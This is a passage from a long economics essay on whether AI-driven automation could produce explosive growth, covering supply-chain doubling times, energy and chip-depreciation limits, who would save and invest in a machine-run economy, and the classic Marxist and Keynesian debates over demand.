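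Machines have taken over far more than 13% of human tasks since 1800, but growth did not explode, probably because people moved to the tasks that remained and customers spent more on them. Davidson and colleagues note that even if the economy passes the threshold, growth could take many decades to become very fast.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), which responds to earlier forecasts of this kind, objects that researchers measured these returns when scientists were scarce, and that returns could be much lower with billions of AI researchers. It also objects that progress in one industry doesn't carry over fully to the rest. A better way of making pizza, for example, may do nothing for hamburgers. Both objections are reasonable, but they bear more on how long growth could accelerate than on whether it could start.

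*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that, besides researchers, AI research needs computing power for experiments and data for training, and that a shortage of either could slow it down. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a growing economy can pay for more of both. But the computers still have to be built and powered, so a shortage of ideas could give way to a shortage of chip plants and electricity. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that automating research might not transform growth by itself.

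### Choosing projects

Wasted investment reduces output more in an economy where machines do all the work. In the Solow model with a capital share of one third, wasting a fifth of all investment lowers long-run output by about 11% but leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. In the AK economy, the same waste lowers the growth rate permanently. With an investment share of 56%, growth falls from 18% to 12.4% a year, and after ten years output is almost 40% lower than it would have been without the waste.

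Could AI help planners avoid this? Calculating what an economy needs was not the hardest part of Soviet planning. In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. According to Binder, he used them in 1945 to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was off by no more than a couple of percentage points.

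The harder problem was that Soviet managers and Chinese officials had reasons to make bad choices or report false figures. Better computers would help catch some false reports, but they wouldn't change how much local governments earn from selling land.

Private investors lose their own money when a project fails, which probably makes them quicker to stop than a ministry. They can still overbuild as a group, especially if each expects the others to drop out. Binder expects firms and countries that control the machines to reinvest most of their output to keep up with their rivals. An investor who builds for that reason may accept a poor return, much as the Soviet Union accepted the cost of the arms race.

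### How compute makes more compute

For compute to reproduce itself, its owners need to turn what it produces into more servers. Tracing a server's supply chain backward shows where people are still needed.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a current server with eight AI chips costs about $275,000, or about $425,000 with its share of the building, cooling, power supply and networking. The server draws about 12 kilowatts. AI can already do some of the work of designing the chips and writing their software, and this is the part of the supply chain it can speed up most easily, because a design is only information.

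Chips are made in plants full of specialised equipment, which can take more than a year to deliver and which technicians install and maintain. Builders and electricians do most of the work of constructing the buildings for these plants and for data centres. Most factories take one or two years to build. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which is close to the fastest anyone now manages.

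Power stations need turbines or solar panels, transformers and cables. The factories that make these need machine tools and steel, and the whole supply chain depends on mines. Producing a tonne of copper means processing about 200 tonnes of rock with heavy machines, most of which have human drivers.

If AI could only do office work, the owners of servers could pay higher wages to attract electricians and technicians from other jobs, but they couldn't build more workers the way they build more servers.

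### How fast could automated industry double?

Binder used American input-output tables for 2017 to calculate how fast the whole chain could copy itself if robots and AI did all the work. He added data on how much equipment each industry uses and how quickly it wears out, and assumed no new technology apart from the AI and robots that replace workers. He then used a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest growth that such an economy can sustain when it reinvests everything. The method finds the mix of industries in which all of them grow at the same rate, so none is held back by a shortage of another's output.

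The table shows how many years output takes to double. Each row adds another cost to those in the row above.

| | Factories keep today's hours | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Firms pay for robots and compute | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Buildings and equipment take time to deliver | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Households also consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

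Even in the last row, output grows by about 26% a year with factories on today's hours, just short of the 30% that counts as explosive, and by about 38% with factories running day and night. These figures measure physical output. Binder doesn't convert them to GDP because prices would change too much.

These rates are far above the 6.5% a year that seemed to be the ceiling at today's productivity, partly because that figure assumes workers still receive most of the output. If robots and AI replaced the workers at almost no cost, each dollar of capital would return about 29 cents a year instead of 11.5, and growth could reach about 24%. The rest of the difference comes from what the economy makes. Much of today's capital is houses, shops and hospitals, and Binder's economy builds almost none of these. Machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17%, and construction from 4.7% to almost 20%.

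The result depends heavily on the price of robots and compute. In Binder's tables, a tenfold increase in their cost raises the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years with factories running day and night, though he writes in his shorter essay that such an increase would not affect growth much. The compute needed to match a human brain is also very uncertain. Binder uses one quadrillion operations a second, from a range that covers four orders of magnitude, so his estimate could be off by more than a factor of ten.

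*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses another method and gets an even faster result. It assumes that a robot doing a $50,000-a-year job could earn its owner at least $250,000 a year, because it works longer hours and more productively than a person. Owners who reinvested that income could double the number of robots within months. The estimate leaves out the time needed to expand the steel, power and electronics industries that robot production depends on, and the return on each robot would fall as robots became common.

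Today's economy would first have to build the industries that fast growth needs. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the quickest path from the current US mix of industries to the fastest-growing mix, with consumption held at its current level. He treats electricity and other utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size. If construction delays are at most a year and at least 30% of output is invested, utilities take about 2.4 to 7 years to double. In a typical case, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3.

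Saving more doesn't help much at the start. Above an investment share of about 70%, extra saving adds nothing, because the industries that make machines are too small to use it. In Feldman's model of the Soviet economy, the machine sector likewise had to grow before anything else could. This weakens the idea that an AI economy could grow explosively as soon as people agreed to consume less.

Binder's model also starts with robots that can already do every job. Latham-Proença's rough guess is that the whole transition would take 15 years. Software and AI research would move within a few years, and power, factories and regulation would take about another decade. Binder argues that predicting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen. That seems mostly right, though full automation could also arrive with robots much more expensive than he assumes.

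Chip plants are probably the weakest part of the calculation. The tables date from 2017, before most of today's AI chips existed, and they treat the United States as a closed economy, even though it imports many of its most advanced chips. In the fourth part of the series, Binder says that chips and robots have longer supply chains than steel or energy and could hold growth back more, but that the effect is harder to work out from basic physics.

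### Energy, minerals and land

Energy is the tightest constraint Binder can measure. He calculates each industry's payback time, which is how long it must run to replace the amount of its own product used to build it, including what its suppliers used. This is about 18 days for steel and 29 for machine tools. For compute it is only about 10 days, which means that making computers takes little computing. It doesn't mean that anyone could build a data centre in 10 days.

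Today's mix of power stations takes about a month to generate the energy used to build it, while solar farms take 19 months. Once an economy has used up its spare energy capacity, it can't grow faster than its energy supply can reproduce itself. With 2030 costs and factories running day and night, the economy in Binder's model doubles in about 1.5 years on solar power, 1.4 on nuclear and 0.9 on today's fuels. The solar figure is probably too low because it includes only four hours of battery storage, which wouldn't last through a night.

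If the economy kept using fossil fuels, building enough capital for it to become four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate. Metals would limit growth less, since mining is only about 1% of output. Even if copper and nickel mines needed three times as much equipment, growth would hardly change.

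Better technology could loosen the energy limit considerably. Binder designs a solar power system with thin panels that last one year instead of 25, and estimates that it could generate the energy used to make it in about 10 days. The system and the factories that make it could together double in 10 days to a month. But the design depends on a kind of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and the estimate covers only energy, so it gives an upper limit on speed.

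Land would eventually stop the growth of solar power. Panels on all of the world's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, more than 300 times the roughly 18 that the world uses now. An energy supply that doubled every two years would reach that level in about 17 years. Building the design above would exhaust known reserves of caesium and iodine long before that, although other materials might replace them. Explosive growth could last a decade within these limits, but not a century on Earth.

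### Chips that lose their value

The AK economy that grew by 12.5% a year while investing 45% of its output lost only 10% of its capital to wear each year. If it lost 25%, it would shrink by 2.5% a year, and it would have to invest half its output to stay the same size. The lifespan of chips could therefore matter as much as the saving rate.

Companies usually spread the cost of AI chips over five or six years in their accounts, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, thinks this is too long. Fortune (2025) reported his estimate that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), argues that heat, electrical stress and faster new models cut a chip's real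 life to about half what the accounts assume.

The evidence on physical failure is more reassuring. The blog post *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* cites data from a supercomputer where more than 95% of the best-cooled chips survived three years, and 60% to 90% survived six. Those were older chips that used less power, so newer ones may fail sooner.

Most chips go out of use because better ones arrive. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of second-hand chips, reports that data centres replace many of their chips about every three years, and finds that resale prices fall faster as chips age. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, sells a newer model that runs AI systems four to five times as fast as its H100, which went on sale in 2022.

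Rental prices show what an old chip can still earn. The price of an hour on an H100 fell from more than $8 at its peak to about $2.10 in December 2025, according to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. It rose again in 2026 and was approaching $3, the technology site Digital Citizen reported. Old chips are worth a lot while computing is scarce, but they would lose value quickly if investors built enough data centres to end the shortage. Today's prices are therefore a poor guide to what old chips would earn in an economy with abundant compute.

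A chip can lose market value while still doing as much computing as before. Suppose a company buys 100 units of computing power for $100. In a year, a tenth of the chips fail and the price of new computing power falls by 30%. The remaining 90 units are worth $63, so the company has lost 37% of its investment, but it can replace the failed units for $7. The economy as a whole therefore needs far less investment to maintain its compute than the company's loss suggests.

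The price of using AI is falling faster than that. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds that the price of running AI models of a given quality falls by about 70% a year, mostly because competitors release better models. Part of this decline comes from software, so the price of computation itself falls more slowly.

The company's loss still matters, because its income has to pay for the next chips. If competitors can buy the same computing power for 30% less, they can undercut the company. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) finds that a new data centre usually earns back its cost within a few quarters. That is plausible at recent prices. At $5.50 per chip per hour, roughly the 2026 rate for Nvidia's newer B200, eight chips in constant use would bring in about $385,000 a year, close to the $425,000 that Binder's server costs. At $2 an hour, the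 same server would take three years to earn back its cost, about as long as many data centres keep their chips.

According to the same paper, data centres add much less to income once the cost of replacing them is subtracted. Replacement costs slow growth more when chips make up more of an economy's capital. Suppose chips lose 35% of their value a year, everything else loses 7%, and people invest 56% of output. If chips are a tenth of all capital, the AK economy grows by about 18% a year. If they are half, it grows by 7%, before counting any gain from cheaper chips. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, data centres are only 0.5% of output, so their short life would hardly matter. Most of the investment would go into machinery, buildings and power, which last much longer.

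## Who would do the saving?

An economy that runs on machines and grows by 18% a year, like the one in Korinek and Suh's model, has to invest about 56% of its output. No state that forced or steered its people into saving kept investment that high, and even Singapore peaked at 47%. In a market economy, enough people and firms would have to choose to put their income into machines instead of consuming it. Whether they would depends largely on who receives the income.

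### Owners save more than workers

People who live on wages spend most of them. People who live on profits usually save a larger part of their income, and so do the firms that earn the profits. In 1955 the economist Nicholas Kaldor built this into a theory of growth:

saving as a share of output = workers' saving rate × labour share + owners' saving rate × profit share

Suppose workers save 5% of their income and owners save 40%. If workers receive 60% of output, the economy saves 19% of it. If AI cuts their share to 20%, the economy saves 33%, without any change in saving habits or any government intervention. But workers consume a smaller share of output because they earn a smaller share. Low wages are one way to suppress consumption, so this kind of saving isn't entirely voluntary.

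However far the labour share falls, the economy's saving rate can't rise above the owners' rate, which is 40% here. In the AK economy, a 40% saving rate would give growth of 10% a year.

In 1962 Luigi Pasinetti pointed out that workers who save also own capital and earn profits, but in his version the owners' saving rate still decides long-run growth. The owners' wealth grows each year by the part of their profits they save, and in a steadily growing economy it has to grow as fast as everything else. So growth equals the owners' saving rate times the rate of profit. If machines earn 40% a year after wear, owners have to save 45% of their net income for the economy to grow by 18%, and 75% for it to grow by 30%.

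### Britain's Industrial Revolution

Britain is the usual example of a country that paid for its industrialisation this way. In a 2009 article, Robert Allen, whose Soviet simulations appear above, called the early decades "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12% and the rate of profit roughly doubled. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, by 123% compared with 90%.

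Investment also rose, from about 7% of output around 1780 to about 12% around 1830, according to the economic historian Nicholas Crafts. In Allen's account, new technology made capital more profitable, profits took a larger share of income, and capital owners reinvested enough of their profits to equip the new industries.

A rough calculation suggests that redistribution explains only part of the rise in investment. If wages were 60% of income in 1780 and lagged as Allen says, they would have been about 46% in 1840, so the share going to owners of capital and land would have risen from 40% to 54%. Investment of 7% of output would have been 17.5% of the owners' income in 1780. At that rate, a 54% share would have raised investment to about 9.5% of output, which accounts for half of the increase. The owners must also have started to save a larger part of their income.

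Historians dispute the wage figures. Gregory Clark, using a different cost-of-living index, found that real wages rose considerably faster than Allen thought. Crafts accepted that wages lagged behind output in purchasing power, but concluded that labour's share of income changed little. Both of Crafts's findings can be true. If bread becomes more expensive relative to cloth, a weaver's wage buys less food, but the mill owner can still pay out the same share of the cloth's value in wages. On that reading, workers were poorer than the growth figures suggest, but owners did not gain a larger share of income to reinvest.

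Even if Allen is right, the effect was small by the standards of an AI economy. Half a century of lagging wages raised the share of output that Britain invested by about five percentage points, to less than half the share the world invests now.

### A boom that lasts while investors believe in it

*Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) gives a modern version of Kaldor's mechanism. In its model, workers spend their whole wage, while capitalists own all the wealth and spend a smaller fraction of it as they get richer. When AI takes over workers' tasks, income moves to capitalists, who save more of it. The extra saving lowers the return investors will accept, so firms can fund projects that would not have been worthwhile before.

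Because AI works as extra labour, it also delays diminishing returns until it reaches a limit, such as a shortage of data or computing power.

The same economy can settle at either of two levels of capital. In Caballero's numerical example, labour's share of income is 67% at the low level and 46% at the high one. The example implies that the economy invests about a quarter of its output at the low level and about half at the high level. The high level's investment share is above Singapore's peak, and the economy sustains it without compulsion.

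The gain from all that investment is modest. Output ends up 60% to 70% higher and wages 8% to 18% higher, depending on the version of the paper's saving rule, of which there are two. Growth then stops, by which point all investment goes into replacing worn-out capital. The machines in this example are much less productive than those in Korinek and Suh's. While firms are deploying AI, a dollar of capital earns about 5.8 cents a year and loses 5 cents to wear.

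The economy can move from the low level to the high one only if investors expect the boom. If they do, they bid up the price of companies well above the cost of building the companies' equipment, which makes it profitable to build more. Interest rates stay fairly high at first. Later, as capitalists get richer and save more, rates fall sharply, which justifies the high prices investors paid earlier.

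If investors lose confidence partway, share prices drop and investment collapses. The capital stock then wears down until the economy is back at the low level. This can happen even if the technology works as well as expected, because the fall in investment is enough to cause the decline that investors feared.

Caballero calls this "a possibility argument", and chose the numbers to illustrate it. With these numbers, the economy is close to losing either its low level or its high level. If AI were about a fifth more productive, the low level would disappear and the boom would no longer depend on belief. The high level would disappear if financing costs rose by one percentage point, perhaps because government borrowing absorbed some of the saving, or if capital lost 6% of its value a year instead of 5%. Since chips lose value many times faster than that, a boom built mainly on chips would need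 AI to be far more productive than in this example.

### When machine income pays for more machines

Edhan and Hellman ask when automation can do without workers' savings altogether. They call AI that does workers' tasks artificial labour, because it works like labour but owners can buy it and build more of it, like capital. Automation reaches "breakaway" when

saving out of capital income + saving out of artificial-labour income ≥ cost of replacing worn-out capital and AI + cost of the next step of automation

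The numbers in this example are made up. An economy produces 100 a year. Its ordinary capital is worth 300, earns 40 a year and loses 5% of its value a year to wear. The other 60 goes to human and artificial labour. Owners save half of their income and workers save a tenth. AI earns three quarters of its purchase price each year and loses 30% of its value. Each further step of automation costs 6.

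| | Early | Later | Later, if AI loses 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of AI's owners | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| Wages | 57 | 30 | 30 |
| Owners' saving | 21.5 | 35 | 35 |
| Investment needed | 22.2 | 33 | 41 |
| Workers' saving | 5.7 | 3 | 3 |

Early on, owners save slightly too little to sustain automation, so it also depends on some of the workers' savings. Later, owners save 35% of income, which covers the 33% the economy needs. Automation has then reached breakaway, even though people still earn 30% of income.

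In the last column, AI wears out faster. The owners' savings fall 6 short of replacing it, and the workers' savings of 3 don't close the gap. Wages used to help pay for AI, but automation has cut them before AI's own income could make up the difference. AI is still profitable, since it earns 75% of its price a year and loses 50%, but breakaway depends on how much of that income the owners save. If they save half, they have 37.5% of the price, which is enough to replace AI that loses 30% a year but not AI that loses 50%.

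Automation can also bring breakaway closer while reducing output. If a machine does a job slightly worse than the person it replaced, the economy produces less, but the income from that job now goes to an owner who saves half of it instead of a worker who saves a tenth.

Breakaway is a much weaker condition than explosive growth because it only requires the economy to maintain its capital and automate a bit more each year. For all the capital in the middle column to grow by 18% a year, the economy would have to invest another 61, far more than owners who save half of their income could provide.

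### When lower wages shrink the capital stock

Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Jeffrey Sachs and Guillermo Lagarda have shown in several papers how automation could reduce saving. The simplest version is in *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization* (Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda, 2018). People in this model work and save a fixed part of their wage when young, then live on their savings and spend everything when old. All the capital in the economy therefore comes from the wages of the young.

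Workers use ordinary machines, while robots produce the same goods with no workers and no diminishing returns. Suppose the economy produces 100 in each generation. Half of it is wages, and the young save half of their wages, which is 25. Capital earns its owners twice its value over a generation, so the 25 earns 50 and then wears out completely.

Now robots improve, so a unit of capital yields 3 instead of 2. Investors move money from ordinary machines to robots until both earn the same return. Workers have fewer machines, and total wages fall from 50 to about 33. Output still rises at first, to 108, because the capital the previous generation saved now yields 75. But the young can save only 17 from their lower wages, so the next generation has less capital and output falls to 83.

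People who were old when the robots improved do very well, because they earned their wages before the improvement and get the return on their savings after it. Everyone born later is worse off. In general, later generations lose if the ratio of capital's share of income to labour's share in ordinary production is larger than the fraction of their wages that the young save. If capital gets a third of income, they lose whenever the young save less than half their wages.

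A tax can reverse the result. If the government takes 17 from the old and gives it to the young, the young have 50 again and save 25. Output stays at 108, and the old keep 58 after tax, more than the 50 they had before. An earlier paper, *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015), found that small improvements in robots can harm later generations in cases where large improvements eventually help them.

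In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Imas distinguishes this loss of output from one caused by a shortage of customers. Here the economy shrinks because it has too little capital, even though firms can sell everything they make.

### Owners who spend and owners who reinvest

The two models give opposite results mainly because they make opposite assumptions about who saves. In Caballero's model, workers save nothing and owners save more as they get richer. In Sachs and colleagues' model, the owners are pensioners who save nothing. Moving income from owners to workers would therefore lower investment in Caballero's model and raise it in Sachs and colleagues'. Robots that can reproduce without limit are not enough for growth. Sachs and colleagues' economy has such robots and still shrinks, because nobody reinvests what the robots earn.

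With full automation, only the owners choose how much to save. If they save less than the fifth of output needed to replace worn-out machines, the AK economy shrinks.

Real owners include both spenders and savers. Pension funds pay out to people who spend the money, while companies often keep their profits and very rich families rarely spend most of their income. Caballero relies on research by Ludwig Straub, who found that richer households spend a smaller share of any lasting increase in income. Chinese firms and government also save a larger share of their income than households do, though part of that reflects state ownership. Owners therefore seem unlikely to spend as much as in the pensioner model, at least in the early years, but nobody knows what they would do after their wealth had grown a hundredfold.

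Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, finds that automation can reduce or increase the capital stock, depending on the model's assumptions. Households in the model differ in skill and wealth, and they save partly in case they lose income. Automation reduces the capital stock when it mostly replaces low-skilled workers, makes existing equipment obsolete and pays its profits to a few owners. It increases the capital stock when productivity gains are larger, equipment lasts longer and more households own a share. Bayraktar uses American data on AI adoption, investment and share ownership to place the United States near the boundary between the two outcomes.

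Concentrated ownership lowers saving in this model, the reverse of Caballero's result, because profits that domestic households don't own leave the economy and aren't reinvested at home. That assumption fits a small country whose AI belongs to foreigners better than it fits the United States. The bad scenario is also deliberately severe, since it assumes that equipment loses about 18% of its value a year with automation, compared with 6% without it.

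Wages matter too, because workers' savings help pay for automation until breakaway. Edhan and Hellman find that more AI raises total wages if AI is a poor enough substitute for people, and lowers them if it is a close one. The threshold elasticity of substitution is 1 divided by capital's share of income, or 2.5 if capital earns 40%. In the model of Sachs and colleagues, robots make exactly the same goods as workers, so better robots always cut wages.

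Workers might also save more before their wages fall. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that AI will one day take over all jobs and that its income will go to households in proportion to the wealth they hold on that day. Each household therefore has a reason to save now for a larger share. But when all households save more, they consume less without any of them gaining a larger share. In the model, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition, while the return on machines falls because there are more of them. Maresca takes the chances of AI arriving from forecasters who follow the subject closely, and notes that most households probably expect life to go on much as it is. If so, few are saving for this reason yet.

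### Could a state that holds consumption down outgrow the others?

While people did most of the work, forcing them to save more raised a country's growth only for a time, as in the Solow model. In the AK economy, a country that did this would keep widening its lead over others. Suppose two countries start with the same output and the same machines. The first invests 56% of its output, as its households choose, and grows by 18% a year. The second forces its people to invest 80% and grows by 30% a year. After ten years the second country produces 2.6 times as much as the first, and after twenty years about seven times as much. Its people at first consume less than half as much as people in the first country, but after about eight years they consume more.

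Democracies might find this hard to match. In an interview with Wilbin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud argues that Western states have treated their citizens well because they needed them. Once AI can do all the work more cheaply, citizens can no longer contribute to the economy, and their only way to get an income is to press for a larger share of what AI produces. Duvenaud thinks governments that restrict civil liberties could then have an advantage.

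The AK economy gives a rough idea of this advantage. If voters moved 10% of output from investment to consumption, growth would fall from 18% to 13% a year. After ten years, a rival that started at the same size and kept investing that output would be about 54% larger. Growth would fall less if owners paid part of the tax by spending less on themselves.

But governments that can force people to save can also waste the money, as Soviet planners and Chinese local governments did. A country that invests 80% of its output but wastes 30% of that investment would grow no faster than one that invests 56% and wastes nothing.

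Forcing people to save may also add little if they would save a lot anyway, or if, as in Binder's model, the industries that make machines are at first too small to use the extra saving.

Savings can also be invested abroad. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) models a world in which capital flows to the countries with the best technology. If AI raises capital's share of income ten times as fast as in recent years, the model projects that the United States will produce 25.3% of world output in 2100 and China 16.9%, assuming the United States keeps a technological lead all century. If capital flows this way, a country that forces its people to save may end up paying for data centres abroad. It would own them and receive their profits, so it could still become richer than its rivals without producing more at home, unless the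 host country taxed or seized the assets. A government that wanted the data centres on its own soil would have to stop its savers from investing abroad, and would probably earn a lower return.

Democracies have historically been richer, although the pattern is less clear than it used to be. Slow Boring's *A warning sign for America about Trump’s personalist rule* points out that most of the richest countries are democracies, and that the exceptions, apart from Singapore, are mostly small and dependent on natural resources. The gap in living standards between China and the rich democracies has narrowed considerably over the past 25 years. But all of these countries needed skilled and willing workers to get rich. If Duvenaud is right that AI will end that need, their record is weak evidence about which kinds of government would have the fastest-growing economies afterwards.

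## Who would buy the output if people consumed little of it?

The owners of an automated economy might save most of what they earn, but someone still has to spend that money on new machines. A firm normally buys machines only if it expects to sell what they make, and if households consume a small and shrinking share of output, it isn't obvious who the customers would be. Marxist economists debated this question around 1900, and their debate already contained most of what economists now say about AI and demand.

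### Machines that build machines

Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist in the Russian Empire, thought output could grow even while consumption shrank. Suppose a factory replaces workers who earned 10 a year with a machine that costs 10 a year to buy, fuel and repair. The workers spend 10 less on bread, and the factory spends 10 more on machinery and coal. Total sales stay the same, though some workers have to move from baking to mining. Owners who consume less and invest the difference shift demand in the same way.

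Bukharin (1925), in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, quotes Tugan-Baranovsky's extreme case of this, in which a single remaining worker runs all the machines. The owners live on part of the output, and the rest is coal and iron used to produce more coal and iron until the minerals run out. In Tugan-Baranovsky's view, crises happen because industries grow in the wrong proportions, for example when mines produce more coal than the furnaces can burn.

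The AK economy could do almost exactly this. If its owners held their consumption at 44 forever while output grew from 100, investment would approach 100% of output and growth would approach 40% a year.

In *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), Rosa Luxemburg objected that Tugan-Baranovsky had proved nothing about real economies. He had put different numbers into Marx's tables of an expanding economy and treated the fact that the sums worked out as evidence. She also saw no reason for capitalists to keep producing extra output if they neither consumed it nor sold it to anyone who would, and called the process a "merry-go-round in thin air". She concluded that capitalism could grow only by selling to buyers outside it, such as peasants, colonies and governments that order weapons.

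Luxemburg tried to show with Marx's tables that goods would go unsold. When she let spending on machinery grow faster than wages, consumer goods worth 16 were left over in the second year, 45 in the third and 88 in the fourth. But the tables also had shortages of machinery and materials of exactly 16, 45 and 88. Total demand was large enough, but the economy was making the wrong mix of goods, which is the kind of crisis Tugan-Baranovsky allowed for. Luxemburg answered that nobody can turn surplus consumer goods into machines. That is true of cloth already woven, but a mill owner can invest next year's profits in a machine works.

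Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik, thought both of them were wrong. He argued that machine makers sell to textile mills, which then make more cloth with fewer people, so an economy that makes more machines ends up with more consumer goods too. He thought mining coal only to mine more coal was worth no more than paying a man to spit at the ceiling all day. His objection may show that such growth is pointless, but it doesn't show that it is impossible.

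The Polish economist Michał Kalecki probably gave the best answer in *The Problem of Effective Demand with Tugan-Baranovsky and Rosa Luxemburg* (1967). He accepted that an economy can sell all its output however little people consume, provided firms invest enough. He argued that Tugan-Baranovsky was wrong to assume they would, and that Luxemburg was wrong to imagine capitalists deciding together whether more investment made sense, because "they certainly do not invest as a class" and each firm looks at its own prospects.

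In Kalecki's example, capital grows by 4% a year and 3% of it wears out, so firms invest 7% of its value each year. Everything they produce sells, and they have no reason to change. Then they become a little more cautious and invest only 6%, a seventh less. People who made machines lose income and spend less, and output ends up about 14% below what the factories could produce. Firms see idle factories and cut investment again, and nothing in the economy pushes growth back to 4%.

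Kalecki thought new technology could keep investment going, because a firm with the latest equipment has an edge over firms that bought theirs earlier, and so has a reason to invest even when sales are flat. Government orders could help too, if the government borrowed the money or taxed profits. Taxing workers to pay for the orders would just reduce what workers buy. Bellofiore (2022), in *Rosa Luxemburg and Michał Kalecki*, reads Luxemburg as worried more about too little investment than too little consumption, which would put her views closer to Kalecki's than he thought.

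### An economy that halves when machines take over

Imas asks when a lack of customers would make an automated economy shrink. He starts with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. Once machines do both jobs, the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so the island sells 200 items a day, although its machines could produce 10,000.

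In his model, households spend a baseline amount whatever they earn, plus part of every added dollar of income. Workers spend 90 cents of an added dollar and owners spend 20. In the simplest version there is no investment, so firms produce only what households buy:

output = baseline spending ÷ (1 − part of an added dollar that households spend)

At first workers receive 60% of income and spend 90 cents of each added dollar, while capital owners receive 40% and spend 20 cents. Households together therefore spend 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.20, or 62 cents, of an added dollar. Baseline spending, which does not depend on income, is 38, so output is 38 ÷ 0.38 = 100. Then AI cuts workers' share to 5%, and households spend only 23.5 cents of an added dollar. Prices fall by 30%, but baseline spending rises only to 40 because people already have most of what they want. Output drops to 40 ÷ 0.765, or about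 52.

Much depends on that small rise from 38 to 40. The table, calculated with the same formula, shows how far labour's share can fall before output starts to shrink.

| Rise in baseline spending as prices fall | Output shrinks if labour's share drops below |
|---|---|
| 5% (Imas's example) | 57% |
| 25% | 46% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 6% |
| 111% or more | never |

If people want only 5% more when things get much cheaper, a fall in labour's share from 60% to 56% is enough to shrink the economy. If they want twice as much, even near-total automation is barely enough to shrink it.

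Imas supports the low figure with the example of artificial light, whose price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s without people using 40,000 times as much. A reader commented under the essay that use per person rose by a factor of about 13,000. If that is even roughly right, light is a poor example of people having had enough of something. Imas also notes that people keep finding new things to want, such as air conditioning and foreign travel.

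### Would owners invest what they save?

Imas's second example is a fairer test because it lets firms invest. Capital is worth three years' output, and the economy invests 15 of its 100 units of output. The figures are consistent with baseline spending of 23 both before and after AI. Households consume 23 + 62 = 85 before AI. If output stayed at 100 after AI, they would consume 23 + 23.5 = 46.5, so investment would have to rise to 53.5. Imas thinks investing more than half of output is unrealistic unless AI creates many more profitable things to invest in. If firms keep investing 15% of their sales, output falls to about 37 and the capital stock shrinks with it.

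Yet the household in Korinek and Suh's model chooses to invest 56% of output. The two models differ in what a new machine earns. In Korinek and Suh's model, a new machine always earns 40% a year after wear, and the household that saves also does the investing, so its savings can't go unspent. In Imas's model, firms invest only to meet expected sales, and another machine earns nothing when existing ones are idle.

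Imas's numbers are also consistent with a boom if the owners invest the 53.5. Capital of 300 would lose 15 to wear and grow by a net 38.5, or 13%, in one year. If output grew as fast as capital, which is plausible when workers receive only 5% of income, the investment share would rise towards three quarters and growth towards 20% a year. Output could therefore fall by more than half or grow by 13%, depending on whether the owners' savings are invested in machines.

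When people want to save more than firms want to invest, interest rates normally fall until more projects become worthwhile. But anyone can hold cash at zero interest, so rates can't go far below zero. Suppose a machine costs 100, loses 10 a year to wear and is expected to bring in 6 a year. The firm would lose 4 a year even if it could borrow for nothing. The purchase would be worthwhile only if the interest rate after inflation were −4% or lower, but with inflation of 2% the lowest possible rate after inflation is about −2%. In Korinek and Suh's economy the interest rate starts near 40%, so it could fall far before reaching that limit.

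It is also odd that Imas's owners save so much, because people who have all they want, now and in future, have little reason to save. In Korinek and Suh's formula, a household that soon tires of extra consumption consumes about 80% of output and hardly grows. For demand to collapse, owners have to want more wealth without wanting more goods, perhaps for security, status or power. Some very rich people probably do. If they keep that wealth in cash or government bonds, firms may lack customers. If they want control of more data centres and factories, they will order them, and those orders will make up for the missing demand.

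Imas thinks weak demand is more likely to slow growth than to reverse it, because he expects automation to be gradual and thinks governments would step in before GDP fell.

### Ghost GDP

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) turns the same worry into a stress test of the financial system. Chen defines "Ghost GDP" as the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of total wages. If output grows by 6% and wages by 1%, Ghost GDP is 5 percentage points, which is the rate at which labour's share of income is falling. The name is misleading, because the output is real and somebody receives the income.

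Chen warns of a spiral in which firms replace workers with AI, wages fall, households buy less, profits come under pressure, and firms replace more workers to cut costs. New kinds of work counteract this spiral.

Chen assumes that households spend 85% of wages and 15% of income from capital. With labour's share at 56%, they consume 54% of output. If the share falls to 40%, they consume 43%, and if it falls to Imas's 5%, less than 19%. Investment and government spending have to make up the rest. But the equations behind the spiral tie consumption to wages and don't let extra saving raise investment, so the return on new capital, which produces the 56% in Korinek and Suh's model, plays no part. Chen notes that published estimates of spending out of capital income are higher, at 30% to 40%. At 35%, a fall in labour's share from 56% to 40% would reduce consumption only from 63% of output to 55%.

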